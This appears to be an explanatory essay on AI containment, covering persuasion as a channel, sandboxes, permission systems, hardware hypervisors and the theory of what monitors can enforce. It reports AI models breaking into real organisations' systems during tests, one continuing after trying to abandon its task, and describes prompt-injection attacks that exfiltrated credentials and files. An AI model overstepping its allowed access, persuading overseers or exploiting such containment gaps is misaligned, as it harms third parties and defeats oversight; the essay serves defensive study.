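How much this restriction limits an oracle's usefulness depends on the task. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from a million, so a restricted oracle could quickly direct the company to a single faulty invoice. If the repair were a 10 kB program, getting it from the oracle would take 80,000 answers at one bit each. Someone also has to write the options before the system can choose among them, which rules out answers that nobody had thought of. Those answers may be the main reason for consulting a very capable system.

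Babcock and colleagues also list running the whole system as a homomorphically encrypted computation, in which the computer works on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the holder of the key can read the output, including any message in it. This method needs far more computing power than an ordinary calculation, and it does not protect the key holder from such a message.

Even a one-bit answer can do harm, such as a false "yes" to the question of whether a new reactor design is safe. Babcock and colleagues wrote that with Yampolskiy's limits even a superintelligent AI could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous, but this is plausible only for tricks that require an argument. Capacity measures how many different messages can get through, while the damage from any one of them depends on what the receiver does with it. A question is therefore safe only if people can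 check the answer or a wrong answer would do little harm. Some later proposals leave the oracle's outputs unrestricted and try to make it safe through its reward, which relies on an assumption about the system's internals.

### The reader as a channel

Most developers want more output from a system than a few bits a day, so people read what it writes. Yudkowsky's role-play games are only weak evidence of what an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to do, because a person played the AI and the games had no comparison group. Babcock and colleagues add that the games and their replication covered only gatekeepers who let the AI out deliberately. Nobody had studied how an AI might get people to open its container by accident, for instance by getting someone unaware of the risk to plug in a cable.

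Experimental evidence on persuasion is now much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to the AI or the human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

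The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people recruited online did. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

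The experimenters then limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. In the first experiment, it had written 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the new limits, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that the advantage comes from delivering more information faster.

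This is unusually direct evidence about containment, because the experiment capped an AI persuader's bandwidth and measured the effect. At six bytes a word, 51 words in 92 seconds is about 3 bytes a second, some 30,000 times slower than the cap that protected a terabyte of weights. The limit made the AI less persuasive, but it still did about as well as the coached debaters, who were some of the best human arguers available and shifted opinions by 9.7 points relative to the neutral chat. The result also comes from tests of particular models. A more capable system might do more with 51 words, and a word limit cannot rule this out.

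Unlike a gatekeeper, the participants had no instruction to resist and stood to lose nothing by changing their minds, and shifting several points on a scale is a much smaller step than breaking a security rule. The fourth experiment comes closer to a costly decision, since participants could give real money to Save the Children. The AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers. Its advantage over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among people who knew more about the subject, at 5.4 points near the upper end of prior knowledge and 7.0 points near the lower end. An engineer who reads one agent's reports for months also has far more contact with it than the participants' 14 minutes.

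Babcock and colleagues concluded from the role-play results that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that above a higher level people should treat even its log files with great care. In later guidelines, they add that alarms may have to censor what they report, because an alarm that quotes the system's text shows that text to the person deciding how to respond. A developer can limit direct contact with a contained system to a few people and screen and train them, but those people would then be exposed to any manipulation the system is capable of. A company can limit the harm from manipulation by not letting the person who reads the billing agent's explanations change its permissions.

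### Withholding information

Limiting the information an AI system has about its container and the people around it leaves it less to use in trying to escape or manipulate people. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues listed material that an AI should preferably not see: personal information about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, and manuals for the software and hardware it runs on. It could also learn about psychology indirectly from novels, and about its surroundings from physics texts.

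They described three versions of this measure, from weakest to strongest. The weakest leaves such material out of the data, perhaps with a content filter to catch what slips in by accident. The second uses a virtual environment with as few clues as possible about the outside world, and they pointed to DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games. The strongest would place the system's own computations inside a virtual world and prove that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about the real one. They doubted that anyone could obtain such a proof, and they warned that a system able to run experiments might work out its environment, as humanity did.

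The Atari example shows why the idea looked feasible. A program trained on game screens and scores can learn only what those contain, and its makers choose the games. The makers of a language model also choose its training text, but it runs to trillions of words, far more than anyone could read. Text from the web includes software manuals, but also material on psychology, negotiation and computer security, and probably published papers on how to contain an AI. The model needs much of this knowledge for its work. A billing agent has to understand databases and operating systems to repair the billing run, even though that knowledge makes it easier to misuse.

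Withholding still works for facts that are local, recent or random. The training text cannot contain the layout of a network that the company built last week. If the company protects a switch with a random 128-bit key, a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and general knowledge does not improve the odds. Developers can also keep the details of their own safeguards out of future training data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's monitoring had simple weaknesses that could disable it, and the company described them only in the report's unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. As a result, outside readers cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

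Limits on input also keep out instructions from strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document so that a model that reads them will follow them. A system that reads only material its operators have chosen is much less exposed than one that browses freely. According to the same commentary, Anthropic argues that large-scale hijacking of its agents must be difficult, because a working method would give its owner free use of expensive models, and no significant operation of this kind is known to have succeeded. This is some evidence against mass hijacking, but weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to take over one particular agent once and would have good reason to keep a working method secret.

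## Sandboxes and permission limits

Restricting a system's messages does little to contain it if it can run code, because code acts directly on files, networks and other programs. A sandbox limits what the code can reach, while a permission limits what it may do with the things it reaches. A sandbox protects the payroll if the company runs the billing agent's code on a machine that holds no payroll files and has no route to the payroll server. If billing and payroll share one database, the company needs a permission that lets the agent's account change the billing tables but not the payroll.

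A permission works only if some program checks every request correctly, while a file left out of the sandbox needs no check. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, describes a scheme that rates the protections in agent sandboxes from 0 to 4. A protection scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the program inside can ignore it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could reconfigure that software, 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox. The scheme covers 26 products, but nearly all of the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

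Permissions can restrict an agent much more precisely than a sandbox can. For example, an agent repairing a billing run needs access to the billing database. A sandbox that includes the database lets the agent change any invoice in it, but a permission can limit the agent to last night's invoices.

### What each kind of isolation separates

An ordinary program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A system call is a request for the kernel, the core of the operating system, to perform the action. Most kinds of sandbox differ in which system calls they allow and which kernel receives them.

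A process sandbox is a set of rules that makes the kernel refuse some of a program's system calls. An operating-system container, which is narrower than a container in the AI-safety sense, also gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes a much smaller set of requests to the real kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor.

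| Mechanism | What it separates | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A program from the files, network and system calls that the rules exclude | The host's kernel and the rules |
| Operating-system container | A group of programs from the host's files, network and other programs | The host's kernel and the software that sets up the separate view |
| User-space kernel | The code from most of the host's kernel | The imitation kernel and the part of the real one that it uses |
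| Virtual machine | A whole operating system from the host | The hypervisor, the imitation devices and the processor |
| Air gap | A computer from every network | The hardware, and the people who could connect it or carry data in and out |

A single flaw in the host's kernel can let code escape from either a process sandbox or an operating-system container. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

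Babcock and colleagues listed two more mechanisms in 2017. A language-based sandbox uses the rules of a programming language to stop code from accessing memory that does not belong to it. This protects only software written entirely in that language, but popular machine-learning libraries for Python and Lua contained parts written in C. Instruction-level emulation imitates the processor one instruction at a time, which makes programs run much more slowly.

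They advised combining mechanisms of different kinds, because mechanisms of the same kind tend to share weaknesses. If two layers each have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the system can find, and the flaws are independent, both layers fail in one case in 10,000. The flaws are not independent if both layers rely on the same kernel or processor.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for protecting information in computers, two of which underlie most permission systems. Least privilege means that every program runs with only the rights its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of systems that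 save time by reusing the results of earlier checks, since the rights may have changed in the meantime.

Least privilege limits the damage a misbehaving program can do, but only to the extent that every access is checked, which is called complete mediation. For example, a billing agent's account may have no right to change the payroll, but the agent could still change it through a forgotten reporting tool that writes to the same tables without a check.

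Credentials need particular care because anyone who has one can use it from anywhere. If the database password is in a file inside the sandbox, the agent's code can read it and may be able to send it out. The company can instead keep the password on the host, where a small program adds it to the requests that the program approves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that nobody can extract a credential that never enters the sandbox, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. This arrangement prevents theft of the password, but the agent can still misuse the database through the approving program while the job runs.

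A short-lived token is a credential with limited rights that soon expires, so a thief gains less by stealing it. A stolen password that stays valid for 90 days gives a thief 90 days of access, while a one-hour token gives at most an hour. Anthropic gives each session of Cowork, its agent for office work, a token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own credentials.

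A mount makes a folder on the host available inside the sandbox, and the company can make it read-only so that the agent can consult last year's invoices without altering them. Cowork also offers a setting that allows reading and writing but no deletion. A folder can contain a shortcut to somewhere else on the host, so the container has to check where a path leads before allowing access.

### Anthropic's three designs

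Anthropic uses different isolation in three products built on its Claude models. In the chat service claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's own servers in a container with a user-space kernel, and its files last for one session. This keeps the code away from the user's computer, but it also means that Claude cannot work on the user's files there. Claude Code, a programming tool, runs on the user's machine and can reach its files, command line and network. Cowork also runs on the user's machine, but its first version put everything in a virtual machine that could see little more than a folder the user had chosen. (Anthropic later moved the loop program out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside.)

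At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these permission prompts. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic reports that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

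Anthropic then added a process sandbox to Claude Code. It lets the agent read files but write only within its working folder, and it blocks network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. But users may read the remaining prompts more carefully, and the limits on writing and network access no longer depend on their attention.

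A permission prompt also gives no protection if the program acts before showing it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, and in three of them code from a project folder could run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed those three by making the program wait for the user's answer. They were failures of complete mediation because the check came too late.

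Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary because Cowork's users are mostly not programmers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge whether a command was safe. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working if the agent gained full control of the guest.

A controlled exercise in February 2026 provides the best evidence for limits of this kind. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with instructions that looked like routine work but included a step that sent credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 trials of the same instructions. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of reach. The defences in the model rely on signs that someone other than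 the user is giving the instructions, but here they came from the user.

Those defences do much better against instructions hidden in web pages or documents. On a benchmark of such attacks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and 100 attempts that adapted to its responses succeeded 5–6% of the time. A separate classifier that approves commands in place of the user misses about 17% of the actions that go further than the user wanted. Twenty-five trials of one set of instructions cannot show how often others would work, but an attacker needs only one set that works. Blocking a connection stops the data from leaving by that route, however plausible the request looks.

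### The approved destination

A network allowlist names the destinations that code in a sandbox may contact. Cowork's list included Anthropic's service because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account on that service. The program enforcing the allowlist let the data through because the destination was approved, so the attacker could obtain the files even though the virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed.

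Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as a grant of every function that the destination offers, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Even a list with one entry can permit a lot. If the listed service can store files, send messages and fetch web pages for any of its customers, code in the sandbox can do all three on behalf of any customer whose credentials it holds.

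Anthropic fixed this with a program that inspects traffic to its service and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The program therefore checks who is making each request, as Saltzer and Schroeder had called for, as well as where the request is going. It still permits anything the service lets the user's own session do. The billing company has the same problem with its mail server. If it lets the agent contact the server, the agent can send mail to anyone unless a further check restricts the recipients.

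Anthropic had written the filter that failed. The hypervisor and the user-space kernel, which many other people had attacked and repaired over the years, held up. Anthropic advises developers to distrust the parts they build themselves. That is sound advice about where to look first, but the standard parts may still have undiscovered flaws, because an attacker who can get out through a badly checked allowlist has no need to look for one in a hypervisor.

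### Test environments that were not offline

People can also wrongly believe that a sandbox is in place. Companies test their models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The environment, supplied by the AI testing company Irregular, did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic learned of this only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed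 the break-ins.

OpenAI and Meta reported similar cases within a week. Meta's case involved its recently released model Muse Spark 1.1 (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Gemini had no working barrier to break, though the case was described as an escape in some headlines, including that of Moon (2026), *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular had told Hamit that the Meta case "did not involve a sandbox escape" (*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, 2026).

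Irregular confirmed that the cases disclosed by all four companies were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The reports are therefore not independent evidence that four companies lost control of their models. They do clearly illustrate a failure that does not depend on a model's architecture, since the same open connection let through models from four developers.

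Anthropic's first search had also missed a case from January 2026, which Muncaster (2026) describes in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and issued a command to abandon it, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, then went on searching and broke into a real system. The run ended only when it reached a resource limit, its token budget, which capped how much text it could process.

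Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models pursued the task recklessly. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

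Isolation would have been the wrong remedy in a different case. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. The relevant question is therefore what the model should have been permitted to do online, and checking that the network was closed would have been pointless.

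#### Verifying isolation

The prompt's statement that there was no internet access had no effect on the network, so it did not qualify as even a strength 1 protection under the rating scheme. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every access path before the tests would have helped find the problem sooner.

Such checks do not need an AI. A short script can run inside the environment, try to contact outside addresses by every method the operators can think of, and report any success. Watching the models is a much less reliable test. There were six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone watching a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. Checking the connection beforehand would also have taken far less work than Anthropic's later search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for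 review. That search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

A script proves only that the paths it tried were closed at the time. Operators therefore have to repeat the check after every change and keep a separate record of traffic at the outer boundary in case they missed a path. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that a customer and a testing company can agree on which systems a test may attack, but the agreement is useless if the environment does not behave as both believe. The commentary therefore calls for a record of the configuration behind each test, so that a company that discovers a fault months later can tell which runs the fault affected.

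On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work after an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this means confirming that monitors, logs, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies also recommend least privilege, single-use machines, and a strict allowlist behind a monitored gateway. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. By December, the Australian Signals Directorate had published guidance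 on the same subject, *Securing AI testing environments*.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into light, medium and heavy according to what developers will tolerate. This division helps explain why developers rarely use the strongest isolation available.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient to set up and use | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
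| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude as working without it | Wiping what the system has learned about its researchers between runs, live outside supervision with regular drills, instruction-level emulation, special hardware |
| Heavy | Large losses of speed and usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, computation on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

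All three of Anthropic's designs count as light containment under this classification. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence, but thought it could be useful for weaker systems and for groups that might make a breakthrough without immediately realizing it. They expected responsible developers to accept medium containment once they knew they were close to human-level AI.

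Sandboxes can interfere with researchers' work as well as use computing time. Babcock and colleagues give a medium rating to a fast and reliable mechanism if it does not work with the tools researchers prefer. They also worried that when a container became too hard to use, researchers would disable something essential to get their work done. Claude Code's permission prompts had a milder form of this problem, because users left them on but stopped paying attention to them. A light sandbox that people leave on may therefore protect more than a heavy one that they work around.

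### Where "any architecture" runs into hardware

A sandbox's guarantee may hold for every architecture, but some architectures are much harder to sandbox. A chess engine or a rule engine can run on one ordinary processor inside a virtual machine. A large neural network needs accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors) that do most of its arithmetic, and it often needs many machines.

Programs use an accelerator through a driver, which is complicated software with direct access to the hardware. A flaw in any function that the driver offers to sandboxed code could let that code escape. Babcock and colleagues considered this a serious risk and were not sure how to deal with it. They suggested checking and restricting a program's calls to the driver, or modifying open-source drivers.

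The risk depends on what the sandbox contains. The billing agent's code does not need an accelerator, and the model can run on separate machines where only the developer's own programs use the driver. An agent that does AI research has to write and run its own accelerator programs, which it cannot do unless its sandbox exposes the driver.

A system that runs on many machines can be contained by one boundary around the whole cluster or by a boundary around each machine. A boundary around the cluster lets the machines inside exchange data freely, but a single machine with a forgotten outside connection exposes all of them. With separate boundaries, the container has to check the traffic between machines. A thousand machines that can all contact one another form 499,500 pairs, and the model slows down if their traffic isn't fast. Babcock and colleagues expected each machine to run a trusted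 enforcement program alongside the untrusted AI, and warned that existing sandboxes were not designed for this.

Strong isolation can also make supervision harder. Companies often install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single program whose contents it cannot inspect, and companies' security teams asked why. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs from inside the virtual machine, but it concedes that reading events afterwards is no substitute for monitoring them live. Programs in a process sandbox are easier to monitor because they remain visible to the host, but this kind of sandbox leaves the host's kernel more exposed.

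### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes redesigning the processor to address several of these difficulties together. It describes a hypervisor for AI models that might try to study their container and break out of it. The motive, as the security writer Schneier (2025) summarised it in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, is that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement.

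On an ordinary processor, a virtual machine and its hypervisor take turns on the same cores (the units that execute instructions). Each leaves traces in shared components, such as memory caches, that may reveal information to the other. Guillotine gives them separate cores and separate memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read and change their contents, or power them down. The separation removes many covert channels between the model and the hypervisor, and the hypervisor's access lets a monitor see inside the container.

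In the design by Mickens and colleagues, the model has no direct access to any device, including accelerators and the network. It places each request in shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request and carries it out if it is acceptable. This is complete mediation in hardware, meaning that every device access is checked. The design forbids the shortcuts that let ordinary virtual machines use devices directly. Those shortcuts exist for speed, so the design could be slow for a model that uses its accelerators constantly.

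Guillotine has six isolation levels:

1. Standard: the model works normally within the usual limits.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs or records more.
3. Severed: the model can use no device, but its memory stays open to inspection.
4. Offline: all cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables.
5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them.
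6. Immolation: fire, flooding or other means destroy the machines.

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation level by itself but can't loosen it. Seven administrators control all other changes to the level. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, and three to tighten it. A model that manipulates people would therefore have to persuade five administrators to loosen its isolation. It would also have to persuade five to block a shutdown, because any three it hadn't persuaded could still order one. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor lose contact with each other, the system goes offline.

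Guillotine's hypervisor makes no assumption about how the model is organised, but the decision to tighten isolation may depend on the model's structure. That decision comes from the administrators or from a misbehaviour detector. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a separate part that someone else will supply, and say that the best detectors are specific to a model. Guillotine also prevents the model's cores from creating new machine code, to block self-improvement. The system can still change, because an interpreter reads programs as data and can run new ones without creating machine code.

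Guillotine's treatment of clusters looks unfinished. Every Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself when it connects to another computer, so the other side knows it may be dealing with a dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors to stop models from improving one another. Mickens and colleagues do not explain how a model too large for one machine would run under that rule.

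The Guillotine paper presents no prototype or measurements. Its design needs new chips and a hypervisor mathematically proven correct, and the paper acknowledges that it would make models more expensive to run. It proposes laws that would require the design for the riskiest models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. Babcock and colleagues class special hardware as medium containment, but without measurements nobody can tell whether Guillotine's costs would stay in that range.

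Guillotine would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because its hypervisor gives a model whatever network access the operators configure, and in those tests the operators had configured it wrongly. The organisations that were broken into would at least have received a notice that an AI model was connecting, if their computers had been set up to check for one.

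## What can be guaranteed without looking inside the system

Guillotine depends on a hypervisor that somebody has proven correct. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues from the theory of computation that nobody could ever prove that a superintelligent system is contained, which would make such proofs pointless. The theorem is correct, but the title overstates it, because the task shown to be impossible is harder than the one a container has to perform.

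### The argument from the halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that applies the first to its own code to predict whether it will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right yes-or-no answer to every case in finite time.

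Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the world according to the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever R would harm people on that input, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that answers yes or no. They show in four steps that this function cannot exist:

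1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I and then, if T stops, performs an operation that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is a calculation with no access to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
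4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm is then also an answer to whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

They apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. They count superintelligence as such a property and conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

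### Refusing an effect instead of predicting it

Under this definition of "containable", the control strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Disconnecting a computer prevents any harm that needs a network, without having to predict what the system will do, but it doesn't meet the definition because it also blocks harmless messages. The theorem rules out a check that never makes either kind of error. It doesn't rule out a container that blocks some harmless runs in order to stop the harmful ones.

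HaltHarm is easy to contain because its harm comes from a single operation. A container that blocks this operation keeps people safe whether or not T stops. Step 3 also relies on containment in the ordinary sense, since T is harmless only because it is cut off from the world.

Undecidability also means only that no single method works for every program, and people may still be able to prove things about a particular one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, yet he accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues give a harder example, the busy beaver. It is the machine that writes the most symbols among simple abstract machines that have a given number of states and eventually stop. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, researchers believed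 that about 40 machines with five states would run forever but had not yet proven it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. This doesn't help in practice, because a program with one kilobyte of memory can pass through about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states before it has to repeat one.

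Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. They dismissed it because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, while a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason not to expect a proof about the AI, but the container is a separate program that its developers can keep small.

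The theorem still matters where one operation has both harmful and harmless uses. If the billing agent can send mail, the container cannot predict which messages will do harm, so it has to block all of them, allow all of them, or apply a rule that will sometimes be wrong. Guaranteeing that no harmful message gets out means blocking some harmless ones too, which makes the agent less useful.

### What a monitor can enforce

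Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only observes a program's steps and terminates the program before it takes a forbidden one. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The term predates the debate about AI and refers narrowly to rules that a program can break only at an identifiable step, after which it cannot undo the violation. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages once it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. It sets the bit at the first read and terminates the program if it later tries to send a message.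 The rule holds for any program that runs under the monitor.

By contrast, a monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. However long the program has failed to deliver, it might still deliver at the next step, so the violation never becomes final. The monitor can prevent the program from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot make it deliver. Adding a deadline in seconds fixes when the violation occurs, but the monitor still cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later built this limit into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

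A rule also covers only the actions it describes. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others obscure, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. Like an ordinary sandbox, the monitor needs complete mediation, meaning that it checks every relevant action, and isolation from the program.

### Why secrecy takes two runs to check

Suppose the agent posts its progress on a status page that the whole office can read, and the company wants the page to reveal nothing about customers. It wants noninterference, which means that secret inputs do not affect what an outside observer can see. Any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ.

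Let the secret be whether a certain customer is insolvent, and consider three programs that all read this fact and then post one word:

| Program | Word posted if the customer is solvent | Word posted if the customer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Done | Done |
| B | Finished | Finished |
| C | Done | Finished |

Program C leaks the secret and programs A and B do not, but the monitor observes only one run at a time. If the customer is solvent, C's run is identical to A's, and if the customer is insolvent, it is identical to B's. Neither run contains a forbidden step, and a monitor that terminated C would also have to terminate A or B. The leak is visible only when two runs are compared. Noninterference is therefore not a safety property, and no monitor can enforce it exactly.

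A monitor can prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on posting after the agent has read a customer record. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually work this way. The drawback is that the ban stops A and B from posting as well as C.

### Running the program once for each secrecy level

Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), avoided the need to detect leaks by changing how the program runs. With two levels of secrecy, the container runs two copies of the program. The public copy receives a default value, such as a blank, in place of every secret input, and the container releases only its public outputs. The secret copy receives the real inputs, and the container releases only its secret outputs. If both copies need the same public input, the container reads it once and passes it to both.

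Under this arrangement, program C posts the same word every time, because the copy that writes to the status page receives a blank in place of the customer's solvency. The container needs no information about how C works. Devriese and Piessens proved, for a small programming language, that every program run this way satisfies noninterference. The proof also covers timing leaks, provided the public copy never has to wait for the secret one. They also proved that if a program already satisfied noninterference and finishes, running it this way doesn't change its outputs.

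The drawback is that everything runs more than once. Devriese and Piessens tested two levels on a JavaScript engine with seven standard benchmark programs and one of their own. Running the copies one after the other at least doubled the time in most cases but used little extra memory. Running them side by side on a two-core processor added 2–25% to the time and 50–100% to the memory. Their own benchmark, which spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, finished sooner than in an ordinary run because the two copies waited at the same time. A language model already keeps its processors busy, so the company should expect to pay for nearly twice the computing, and more for each additional level.

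Multi-execution guarantees secrecy for every program, but it guarantees sensible behaviour only for programs that would have kept the secret anyway. If outgoing mail counts as public and invoice amounts as secret, the public copy will mail blank invoices. To avoid this, the company would have to specify which secrets may leave and to whom. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extended the technique to allow such deliberate releases. Nobody seems to have found a way to avoid running multiple copies. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) reports that noninterference violations cannot be detected precisely, and that every known method that leaves secure programs undisturbed uses multi-execution.

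Randomness complicates even the definition of a leak. If a program picks "Done" or "Finished" by tossing a coin, two runs can differ without leaking anything. One fix is to require that the set of possible outputs be the same whatever the secret is, but this misses differences in probability. A program could post "Done" 50% of the time for a solvent customer and 60% of the time for an insolvent one. It would meet the requirement because both words are possible in both cases, yet an observer who collects about 265 posts can tell the cases apart with 95% reliability. A stricter definition compares the probabilities, but it is harder to work with.

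Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to running randomised programs with their method, since the public copy still never receives the secret, but they left the formal proof undone and considered it a considerable challenge. Randomness also makes the system less useful. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from its probabilities, so the two copies may choose different repairs, and the public copy would then describe a repair that the secret copy never made. Giving both copies the same random seed helps as long as their inputs agree, but they may diverge after the first secret input.

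### Treating the program as a black box

*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) examines how much a container can enforce without inspecting the program's code. The container may observe and change inputs and outputs, and run extra copies of the program with different inputs. It must handle each input in finite time before the next one arrives, so it cannot wait to see how the run ends before releasing outputs.

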